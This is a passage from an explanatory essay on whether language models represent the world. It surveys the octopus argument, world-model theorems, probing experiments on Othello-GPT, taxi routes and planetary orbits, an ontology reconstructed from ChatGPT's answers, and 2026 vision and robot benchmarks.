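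More messages would help, since people talk about towns and siblings in very different ways. The octopus doesn't know what those words refer to either, but perhaps only one set of things would fit all the patterns at once. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers some support for this, reporting that researchers can match language models' internal representations of words to vision models' representations of images closely enough to find the right visual concept from text alone. This suggests that an octopus that came ashore could learn very quickly which things were the coconuts. It doesn't show that the octopus already knows what a coconut is, because the octopus has no images to match its words to.

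Whether the octopus grasps any meaning before then depends partly on what "meaning" is. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that models trained on text fail if meaning is reference, the thing a word picks out. They may succeed if it includes what Gottlob Frege called sense, the way in which an expression presents its referent. ("The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense.)

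Bender and Koller's premise is hard to test by measuring how well models perform. They wrote that if models trained on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as well as other systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but might instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, but developers also train them on people's feedback, and often on images or the results of running code. Bender and Koller accept that a model can learn some meaning from such data.

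### Evidence that somebody else gathered

Gomes and Shyam (2024) replied in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* by asking what the octopus could *know* about the islands, instead of what its messages mean. They call their approach knowledge-first, but they define knowledge as justified true belief. They accept almost any account of belief that doesn't exclude machines from the start.

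One argument against the view that evidence must come directly from experience draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that evidence is any knowledge that people use in successful inferences to further knowledge. Tycho Brahe observed the planets, Johannes Kepler inferred from the observations that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton inferred the law of gravity from Kepler's results. Kepler's law was Newton's evidence, although Kepler had inferred it. People also keep knowledge after forgetting the experience behind it. Bird remembers that lead melts at 327.5 °C but not what he saw or heard when he learned it.

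Gomes and Shyam add that human text records much of what people have found by investigating the world. They ask how the octopus's access to the islands differs from human access to viruses and quarks, which scientists know about mostly from numbers and graphs on screens. They suggest that if the islanders reported enough of what they knew, the octopus "just might know what is up". They limit this claim to knowledge that someone can put into sentences, and accept that a language model doesn't know how to ride a bicycle.

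This reply succeeds against the claim that nobody can know about things they have never encountered. But Newton could read Kepler, and a physicist who studies quarks knows what a detector is and what the graph on the screen measures. The octopus starts with messages it cannot read, and on Bird's account it can use Kepler's law as evidence only if it already knows the law. At first it knows only facts about signals, such as that one usually follows another. So the reply works for the octopus only if there is some way to get from facts about signals to facts about islands. Experiments are needed to find out whether any real model has done this.

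Gomes and Shyam think there is already plenty of evidence that models have learned how the world is. People have learned new strategies in chess and Go and new facts about how proteins fold from AI systems, and have used this information to learn more. Gomes and Shyam conclude that the information was knowledge, because evidence is knowledge. But a thermometer also gives people evidence, and the resulting knowledge belongs to the people who read it. People can learn from a machine's output, but that doesn't establish whether the machine knew anything.

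### Worldly knowledge

Yildirim and Paul take Bender and Koller's warning seriously, but they think a model trained on text might acquire some of what they call worldly knowledge. Their account is the closest to the ontological sense of knowing. Someone has worldly knowledge of a proposition only if it is about real-world things and processes and they use a world model to grasp what it is about.

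By a world model they mean a structure-preserving, or homomorphic, representation. A mapping f from things in the world to internal states is homomorphic if, whenever things stand in a certain relation, the internal states that represent them stand in a corresponding one:

if R(x, y), then R′(f(x), f(y))

Omar's mental map assigns each town a number of kilometres. If R is "lies further along the road than", then R′ is "is a larger number than". Town D lies further along the road than town B, and D's number, 15, is larger than B's, 4. Yildirim and Paul also require the representation to capture causes, so that a person can use it to work out what would happen if, for instance, somebody pushed a ball.

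When Omar reads off his map that B is 11 kilometres from D, he has worldly knowledge of the distance. Ruth doesn't if she is only remembering an entry in her table. Yildirim and Paul think that worldly knowledge includes much of what people ordinarily know, but people also often know things the way Ruth does. For example, someone can know the melting point of lead without any model of how metals melt. A language model that has only memorised facts therefore resembles people in how they know some things, but not in how they know their own city.

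### From prediction to compression

*Do Large Language Models Have an Internal Understanding of the World?*, by Millière and Buckner, describes Jacob Andreas's 2022 argument that predicting the next word could lead a model to represent the world. A text is evidence of whatever caused someone to write it, including the author's beliefs and intentions and the situation the author was describing. A model that represented these causes would be better at predicting how the text continues. The octopus needs to make the same kind of inference, from signals to their causes.

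Yildirim and Paul reach a similar idea through compression. Better predictions make text compress into a smaller file, because a program can store a token in about −log₂ p bits if its model gives that token a probability of p. A token with a probability of 1/128 takes 7 bits, while one with a probability of 1/2 takes only 1. Even with billions of weights, a language model has far too few to memorise all its training text, so it has to find shorter ways of capturing the patterns.

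Sometimes the most compact way to store text is to represent what the text is about. If the training text gives the distance between every pair of fifty towns on a straight road, a model would need much less room if it stored only the gaps between neighbouring towns and added them up. It would then have something like Omar's map. Yildirim and Paul speculate that compressing text in this way might recover the process that generated it.

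The argument has a gap because the same data can be compressed in many ways. Millière and Buckner give the example of the sequence 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, which is easier to remember as "the prime numbers" than as a list. But another short rule, 2 and 3 followed by every number one less or one more than a multiple of six, gives the same sequence. The rules agree up to 23, but the second then gives 25, which isn't prime. A model trained only on primes up to 23 could have learned either rule.

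A longer list of primes would eliminate the wrong rule in this case, since it would skip 25. In language, it is harder to tell whether the training text rules out every shortcut that works most of the time. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes such a shortcut in a system that learned to play a video game with a paddle, a ball and bricks. The system seems to have relied on patterns of pixels specific to that version of the game, without any notion of a paddle or a ball.

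Text also has several causes. Grammar shapes it, as do the ways people set and carry out tasks, and a model might recover these and little else. Even a model that recovered an author's beliefs perfectly would represent the world only as the author saw it, mistakes included. In 2023 Yildirim and Paul called it a "leap of faith" to think that language models do, or even could, recover the causal structure of the world. They were encouraged by a small model that had learned to represent an Othello board from lists of moves, but pointed out that each square had its own token. Ordinary language doesn't label the parts of the world so neatly.

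### A ball on a box and a sphere on a cube

Yildirim and Paul illustrated their doubts with a small test of GPT-4, then a leading model. They asked it ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it chose the ball on the box every time. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it chose the cube on the sphere eight times out of ten.

Someone who pictures the objects should give the same answer both times, because a sphere is shaped like a ball and a cube is a kind of box. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 might have judged how plausible each phrase was from which words tend to occur together. That method would work for common phrases but fail for rare ones.

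They judged the answers by their own intuitions, which could be wrong. A small cube can sit stably on a large sphere if the sphere is held still and the surfaces aren't slippery. But the change of answer is suspicious whichever answer is right. The test is now only of historical interest, since it used one pair of questions and a model that is several generations old. It could show that GPT-4 didn't consistently use a model of how objects balance, but not that it lacked one.

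Yildirim and Paul point out that a coarse or incomplete model of the world is often good enough, and that a detailed one takes a lot of computation to run. To predict whether spilled water will flow left or right, a person needs only a rough idea of the slope, but predicting its exact path takes much more. They cite research in which people planning a route through a maze seem to represent only some of the walls. So they expect a language model to acquire as much worldly knowledge as it needs for the tasks that come up often in training, and to do worse when a question requires more detail.

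### A model of the world or a model of the text

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a structure inside a language model doesn't represent part of the world just because it is arranged like that part. Matching structures are easy to find, as Newman's objection to Russell showed. The model also has to exploit the match, which means that its processing has to respond to the internal structure, and its success has to depend on how well that structure matches the thing represented.

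It is hard to establish that a model trained on text has learned how colours relate to each other, and not just how people use colour words. People use the words for similar colours in similar ways, so a model that had learned only how the words are used would also have an internal structure that resembled the colours. That resemblance might be a side effect, and the structure's match with the text might fully explain what the model can do.

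Williams uses an example about Poland to separate predicting text from stating facts. In the example, the capital has moved from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard yet, and a language model still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write, but failed if its task is to name the capital. Williams suggests determining a model's task from what its training rewarded. The first round of training rewards likely continuations, whether or not they are true. Later training often rewards answers that people judge to be good, which brings in standards such as truth.

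This makes post-training more important than the debate about the octopus suggests. But people can reward an answer only for seeming true to them. If they haven't heard about Kraków either, they will reward "Warsaw". Christiano and colleagues had the same worry about their human simulator, which reports what people would believe rather than what is true. Rewards that depend on results, such as whether a program runs, don't have this particular problem.

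### What a capable agent must contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to meet a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, however it was trained. They also proved that an observer can recover this model just by giving the agent different goals and watching what it chooses.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that the term "world model" is still ambiguous, and here it means something narrower than in Yildirim and Paul's work. It is a set of estimated probabilities, one for each way in which an action could change the environment from one state to another. The theorem makes these assumptions:

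- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. The probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent can see the whole state of the environment, and it doesn't choose at random.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as getting to the kitchen at some point and then immediately turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences.
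- For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A perfect agent has a δ of 0.

If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the recovered estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and at most 0.01 if it can handle goals of 5,001 steps. If the agent is half as successful as the best possible one (δ = 0.5), the error at 51 steps is at most about 0.14.

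In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a sticky door succeed 70% of the time. Its goal is to try the door ten times and either open it *more than* r times or open it *at most* r times, and its first action commits it to one of these options. When r is 6, "more than six" has a probability of about 65%, so a capable robot chooses that. When r is 7, "at most seven" has a probability of about 62%, so the robot switches. Anyone who sees it switch there can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time, even if the robot never outputs a number. An imperfect robot may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

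The result holds only for agents that plan ahead. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover the probabilities from an agent that only pursues goals for the next step. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

The theorem is less surprising given the kind of goals it uses. A robot that bets well on how often a door will open must have information about how often it opens. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) describes success at these goals as equivalent to modelling the probabilities, and points out that an agent trained to maximise a single reward may have only part of the information.

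Richens and colleagues' bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, but only if the agent keeps the same δ for longer and longer goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that no imperfect agent can do this if it chooses each action from its goal and the current state alone. They therefore test an agent on one transition at a time, such as logging in to a website. Where the agent does well, its behaviour determines an accurate estimate of that transition's probability, but elsewhere its behaviour doesn't determine how the environment works. This fits Yildirim and Paul's expectation that a system will model some parts of the world much better than others.

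### What the recovered model leaves out

Richens and colleagues say they have shown that the agent's choices encode the model, but not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no "deeper epistemological claims" about what the agent knows. Ruth's table determines the layout of the road even if she never works it out. Likewise, a researcher with a well-chosen set of goals might recover a model that the agent never uses.

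The model also does not specify what the states consist of. The researchers decide what counts as a state, and the proof would be the same if they replaced "in the kitchen" and "at the charging station" with numbers. An agent could therefore pass every test without dividing its surroundings into rooms, doors and dishwashers, but knowing what exists seems to require some such division.

The model also doesn't always show what causes what. If a machine's lamp lights up whenever its motor hums, the lamp might be switching on the motor, or the motor might be powering the lamp. Richens and colleagues explain that an agent can meet all its goals without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other, because the probabilities are usually compatible with either direction of causation. The difference would matter only if the environment changed, for instance if somebody removed the lamp.

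Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed the unrealistic assumption that the agent sees everything and also allowed it to choose at random. The extended theorem holds even for an agent that cannot tell any of the states apart. But the goals still have to concern the real states of the environment, so an agent can achieve a goal without finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, it can achieve them perfectly without knowing the world behind its observations.

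The octopus is in this position if its goal is to send replies that sound right, because that goal concerns only messages. The theorem doesn't imply that it has a model of the islands, however well it does. But someone could judge the octopus by whether the islander escapes from the bear, which is a goal about the island. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail such a test. If it kept passing a wide enough range of these tests, the theorem would imply that it had learned a good deal about how the island works, even if it had never seen the objects there.

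## Experiments on whether models represent the world, 2022 to 2026

Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that a capable enough agent's choices encode a model of its surroundings, but not that anything inside the agent uses that model. Researchers can check for this in a neural network by recording its activations, searching them for a pattern arranged like the world, and then altering that pattern to see whether the output changes.

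### How a probe works

The usual tool for the search is a probe. Researchers run a model on many inputs, record its activations at one layer (a stage of the computation), and note the true value of whatever they are looking for, such as the position of a town. They then train a much simpler predictor to get from the activations to that value. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation a by a fixed weight w and adds up the results:

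estimate = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

If the probe's estimates are accurate for inputs it was not trained on, the activations carry information about the quantity. But the model may not use that information. The rock in Flint's example also carried information about human affairs, in the sense of mutual information, though nothing in the rock used it.

Suppose Ruth and Omar have each learned many roads, Ruth as tables of distances and Omar as lists of positions, and a researcher can read the numbers in their heads. The researcher trains a linear probe to find the position of town C. It works perfectly on Omar, who has stored that number. It works just as well on Ruth, even though she has never worked out the layout, because the distance from A to C in her table always equals C's position.

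The researcher can tell Omar and Ruth apart by changing the number that the probe reads. If it changes from 9 to 11, Omar will answer that C is 7 kilometres from B instead of 5, and his answers about D and E will change to match. Ruth will change only her answer about the distance from A to C.

Another problem is that a more complicated probe may compute the information itself instead of finding it in the model's activations. The list of moves in a board game determines the position on the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the position from activations that only record the moves. Researchers therefore train the same probe on a network with random weights. If it does equally well there, its success is not evidence that the model learned to represent the position.

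### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, took all these steps with a small language model called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, and the legal moves depend on the discs' current colours.

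Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a sequence of tokens, one for each square where a player placed a disc. The network received no rules, and nothing in its input showed that the squares form a grid or that discs have colours. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, down from 93.29%. It had not simply memorised games, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues retrained it without any game that began with one particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games.

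They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did poorly, with error rates above 20% at every layer. A slightly more complicated probe, a small neural network, was wrong about only 1.7% of squares at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of squares in a network with random weights, so Othello-GPT had learned something that made the board much easier to read.

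Finally, Li and colleagues changed the network's representation of the board. They picked a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations until the probe classified the disc as black. They had to repeat the adjustment in five successive layers, because later layers also used the record of earlier moves and partly restored the original colour. If the network worked out legal moves from this representation, its predictions should now fit the altered board.

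After the adjustment, the network's predictions closely matched the legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 test positions, the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out, fell from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game could produce, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network had never been trained on such positions, so it could not have learned from examples which moves follow them.

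This last step matters most because the results of the others could be explained without the network using a representation of the board. The network might predict legal moves with a large collection of rules of thumb about sequences, and a probe might happen to recover the board from its activations even though the network doesn't use that information. Neither possibility explains why changing the colour of one disc in the activations leads to the right set of new moves. In Williams's terms, the network exploits the match between its activations and the board.

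The linear probes had done poorly because of the labels they used. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that linear probes can read Othello-GPT's board if they look for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so it has to track which discs belong to the player about to move. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, and no fixed weighted sum can follow that switch. ARC worried about the same problem on a larger scale, that an AI might describe the world in terms its questioners would not think to look for.

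The result also holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. The models learned very similar features, which Yuan and Søgaard could match between models with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples.

But a list of moves completely determines the state of the board, whereas ordinary text leaves out most of a situation. Yildirim and Paul also point out that the network needed more than a million games to learn a tiny world, and that nobody knows whether even the largest collections of text cover the real world as densely.

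### Colours, places and dates

Researchers have looked for similar structures in models trained on ordinary language. Colour is a convenient subject because a standard three-dimensional space places colours that look alike to people close together. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of colours in this space with the similarity of their representations in language models trained only on text. According to Yildirim and Paul, the two matched better than chance would explain, but the correlation was only about 0.2, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.

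In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tried a different method with larger models, including GPT-3. They put a few examples from one part of the colour space, such as shades of red, into the prompt, and the models then did better than chance on the rest of the space.

Yildirim and Paul expected larger and better models to match the colour space more closely. They still thought the weak correlation was informative, because the space is simple and people write about colour a lot. If models learn only a little about something so simple from text, they may learn even less about how objects move or how rooms fit together. Williams's objection applies here too, because even this weak match may reflect only how people use colour words.

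The results for geography were much clearer. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 language models the names of places and trained linear probes to read latitude and longitude from the models' activations. They did the same for dates, using names of historical figures, titles of artworks and other items. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) describes the main result as a map of the world that appears when one projects a model's representations onto the right plane.

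A probe can produce a recognisable world map even if the model's activations indicate only which country each city is in. If the activations for "Lyon" and "Marseille" both indicate France, the probe can learn a typical latitude and longitude for France and place both cities within a few hundred kilometres of their true positions. Checking whether the probe puts Lyon north of Marseille is therefore a better test than checking whether the whole map looks right. Even a probe that placed every city perfectly would not show whether the model uses those positions when somebody asks it for directions.

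Structure can also appear in models trained on data other than language. Yildirim and Paul mention a model from Meta that learned to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. A linear probe could extract from the model which parts of a protein touch each other once it has folded, although the training data contained only sequences.

### Directions through an impossible Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found models that passed the usual tests but lacked a coherent map. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them through a network of 4,580 intersections. Each training text gave a start, a destination and directions such as "north" and "east". They trained some models on the shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly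 altered, and some on random walks.

At least 96% of the routes that each model produced were possible, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest routes were the shortest. A linear probe could usually identify the intersection the taxi had reached.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that such tests are too easy, and invented a game to show why. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Checking one move at a time therefore reveals very little about whether a program represents the board.

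They based a stricter test on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result in the theory of formal languages. Its consequence here is that two situations are the same exactly when the same sequences of moves can follow them. If two taxis with the same destination reach the same corner by different routes, a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations for both. If they are at different corners, it should find the sequences of turns that are possible from only one. The results were:

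| Model trained on | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same situation treated alike | Distinguishing sequences found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | almost 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest routes, street lengths altered | almost 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random wandering | almost 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The first row shows how misleading a probe can be. A probe can usually recover the taxi's location from the model's activations, yet the model hardly ever treats two taxis in the same situation alike. The model must therefore rely on something other than that location when it chooses turns.

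Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that the models' directions implied. They fixed the intersections in their real places and added a street wherever a route required one. The map for the model trained on random wandering included impossible streets, such as one labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets. Occasional errors do not explain this, because when Vafa and colleagues added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

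They then forced the models to take detours. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal turn, the model trained on shortest routes produced a possible route 69% of the time, down from 99%. The model trained on random wandering did far better, and still produced a possible route 74% of the time when three turns in four were random. That model's directions also implied an impossible map, so an incoherent map evidently does not prevent a model from being useful in unexpected situations, though it remains unclear when the model will fail.

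On the same test, a version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well. Another version, which Li and colleagues had trained on tournament games, usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board, and it broke down as soon as Vafa and colleagues forced it to make unexpected moves. The versions probably differ because random games, like random wandering, include many situations that skilled players and taxi drivers avoid. This is a concern for models trained on ordinary text, because people also write with a purpose and seldom describe what would happen in situations that nobody cares about.

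Large language models did no better on a small logic puzzle. Vafa and colleagues gave them statements about who was sitting in which of three seats. When the statements settled the arrangement, GPT-4 always answered correctly. But when two different sets of statements left the same arrangements open, only 21% of the time did it allow the same further statements after both. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the figure means little for current models.

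### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shape of their orbits, which Newton later explained by a force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits also gets as far as the force. They trained a model of 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is 1 when predictions are exactly right, and 0 when they are no better than always guessing the average.)

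To find out what the model had learned, they gave it a new task and watched how it generalised. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and the sun as

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Anyone who had been predicting orbits with this law would need only a few examples to start giving the forces as well. Vafa and colleagues trained the model further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

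Vafa and colleagues repeated the experiment with thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described the model's answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include the distance from the sun. When they gave another predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered the correct law every time.

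They found something similar in Othello. When they trained models that already predicted legal moves to output the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes, but the mistaken boards frequently allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the real boards. The models had kept as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move.

This result is compatible with the success of Li and colleagues' probes because the two experiments measure different things. Li and colleagues showed that Othello-GPT used a representation of the board while predicting moves. Vafa and colleagues tested whether models use the board when they learn something new. Omar would use his knowledge of the layout in both situations. If somebody told him the bus fares from A to two of the towns, he would use the layout to guess the other fares. A network may have a good representation that helps with one task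 but not another.

Liu and colleagues replied in 2026 that the failure with orbits came from the design of the model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens. The token for one position is initially no more similar to its neighbour than to a token for the far side of the solar system, so the model has to learn that space is continuous. Liu and colleagues found that it had only partly learned this. A linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. A model that does not represent distances properly cannot learn a force that depends on them.

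They made three changes:

- They gave the model positions as numbers instead of tokens, so that nearby positions look alike from the start.
- They added noise to the positions during training, so that the model learned to tolerate its own small errors, which otherwise build up as it predicts each position from earlier predictions.
- They limited how many past positions the model could use.

With the first two changes and a long record of past positions, the model became a Kepler. It fitted an ellipse to the path so far and continued the curve. With a short record it became a Newton, and Liu and colleagues found representations of the force inside it. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, for a short time step Δt,

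next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. They are not enough to fit an ellipse, so a model with a short memory has to find another way.

The reply shows that a model can learn the force through training on prediction, but not that a general-purpose model would do so unaided. Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for when they chose how much of the past to hide, although the assumption that the future depends on the immediate past is common throughout physics. Their main dataset was also simpler, with each planet moving alone around a fixed sun of constant mass, so the model could learn how the force depends on distance but not how it depends on the masses of both bodies.

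Accurate prediction is also not enough to establish what a system represents. The two models can both predict a planet's path around the sun, but one represents a curve and the other a force. Only the model that represents the force would help somebody work out what would happen if a second star passed by.

### What a text treats as existing

A model that writes English also sorts things into kinds, at least in the text it produces. Philosophers have a way of working out which kinds of thing a text requires, without asking what goes on in its author. In "On What There Is" (1948), W. V. Quine proposed that we rewrite a theory in the notation of logic, where "there is something such that" becomes ∃x. The theory is *ontologically committed* to whatever the variable x has to range over for its statements to be true. "There is a prime number greater than 100" becomes

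∃x (x is a prime number and x > 100)

and this can be true only if there are numbers. Other statements carry less commitment than they seem to. "The average family has 1.8 children" does not commit anyone to a strange family with a fraction of a child, because it is only a way of comparing the number of children with the number of families.

Köhler and Neuhaus used a related definition of commitment, based on what a text logically entails, in their study of ChatGPT. They did not ask ChatGPT which categories it used, because it answered that question with categories from philosophy books and not necessarily with the ones in its other answers. Instead they asked, for example, what the difference is between a monkey and a hammer, and then followed up on the categories in the reply, such as "living organism" and "inanimate object". From the categories that recurred across many conversations,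 they reconstructed a hierarchy. Everything is an entity, and entities divide into:

- **concrete entities**, which are either objects (natural ones such as birds and stones, or artificial ones such as hammers) or occurrences, such as a bird flying past a window;
- **abstract entities**, which include concepts, values, processes such as photosynthesis, and characteristics such as the roundness of apples in general;
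- **features**, such as the roundness of one particular apple, which can be concrete or abstract.

Much of this is traditional, and the division between living and non-living things goes back to Aristotle. Some of it is odd, such as classing a skateboard ride as a process, and therefore abstract, but a kickflip during the ride as an action, and therefore concrete.

The answers were mostly stable, but ChatGPT sometimes contradicted itself. Asked the same question in two conversations, it said in one that a shadow is a concrete entity and in the other that it is not. It also said that the late Kirk Douglas is the father of Michael Douglas, but gave conflicting answers about whether it follows that Kirk Douglas exists. Philosophers also disagree about whether only present things exist or past things do too, but each tries to stick to one view.

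These contradictions are a problem for the definition. In standard logic a contradiction entails every statement, so a text that says a shadow both is and is not concrete also entails that unicorns exist. Köhler and Neuhaus avoid this in practice by keeping the categories that ChatGPT used consistently and fitting their hierarchy to as much of the text as possible, so the hierarchy is partly a result of their own tidying. They also doubt that it describes anything ChatGPT has in mind. They suggest that it approximates the common sense of the millions of people who wrote the training text, most of whom have probably never decided whether a shadow is concrete.

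The study used GPT-3.5, whose answers could vary with slight changes in wording, so its hierarchy may not hold for the models of 2026.

A text may be committed to the existence of something that does not exist. Eighteenth-century chemists wrote that burning wood releases a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. A model trained on their books could reproduce this commitment. Reconstructing the categories in its answers would then show how chemists once divided up the world, and a probe might find a representation of phlogiston in its activations. Only an investigation of burning wood could show that the chemists and the model were wrong. Knowing in the ontological sense requires a grasp of what exists, so neither method can establish it without an independent account of the world to compare with the model.

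### Pictures and robots in 2026

Leading models now take in images as well as text, so researchers can test them on scenes as well as descriptions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four similar ones. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of an image that have no steam rising from them. On a single attempt, the five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. But the chance that they would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times in a row averaged 85.8%.

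Mistakes about images accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. People, by contrast, did best on the visual questions and worst on those involving mathematics or reasoning, where the models were strongest. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also identifies counting as a weakness. For 61.8% of its counting questions, no model gave a correct answer in an early round of tests.

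More reasoning hardly improved the models' performance on visual questions. It raised Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55.1% to 97.5% on Kelly and colleagues' strict measure for mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for visual ones. This suggests that many of the visual errors arise before the model starts to reason. Someone who has lost their glasses may miscount the mugs on a table and still know what mugs are and how steam behaves. So the visual errors are poor evidence that a model lacks a representation of the world, though they show that it cannot always connect that representation with the scene it is shown.

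In a smaller but more revealing group of errors, 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false assumption in the question, instead of responding to the detail that Kelly and colleagues had changed. A model that worked out its answer from the situation described would take the change into account. Yildirim and Paul suspected that GPT-4 was similarly relying on familiar wording when it gave different answers about a ball on a box and a sphere on a cube.

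These figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. They also discarded questions that too many people failed.

Robots provide a harder test because a robot has to act on what it sees. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice runs and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

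OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. But the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

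The successes consist of reaching goals in a simulated physical world, not just producing plausible text, and Richens and colleagues' theorem is about this kind of success. But ten tasks are far too few for the theorem to apply, and a robot can often do without a detailed model of the world if it corrects its mistakes as it goes, like Flint's clumsy go-kart. A language model can move the robot's hand, look at the result and try again. Some of what it has learned about the robot is in its notes and code, so a good score does not show how much is in the model itself.

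The failures are just as hard to interpret. A model might represent a shirt and a washing machine accurately and still be unable to close a robot's three fingers on the cloth. In earlier tests with robots, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. The same model, with the same representation of the room, could therefore look competent or incompetent depending on how it controlled the robot.

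To find out whether GPT-6.2 Astra represents the room, researchers would have to run the kind of experiment that Li and colleagues ran on Othello-GPT. They could look for the washing machine's position in the model's activations, edit the activations to shift that position a metre to the left without changing the camera image, and see whether the robot walks to the wrong place. OpenAI has not released the model's weights, so for now only OpenAI could run that experiment.
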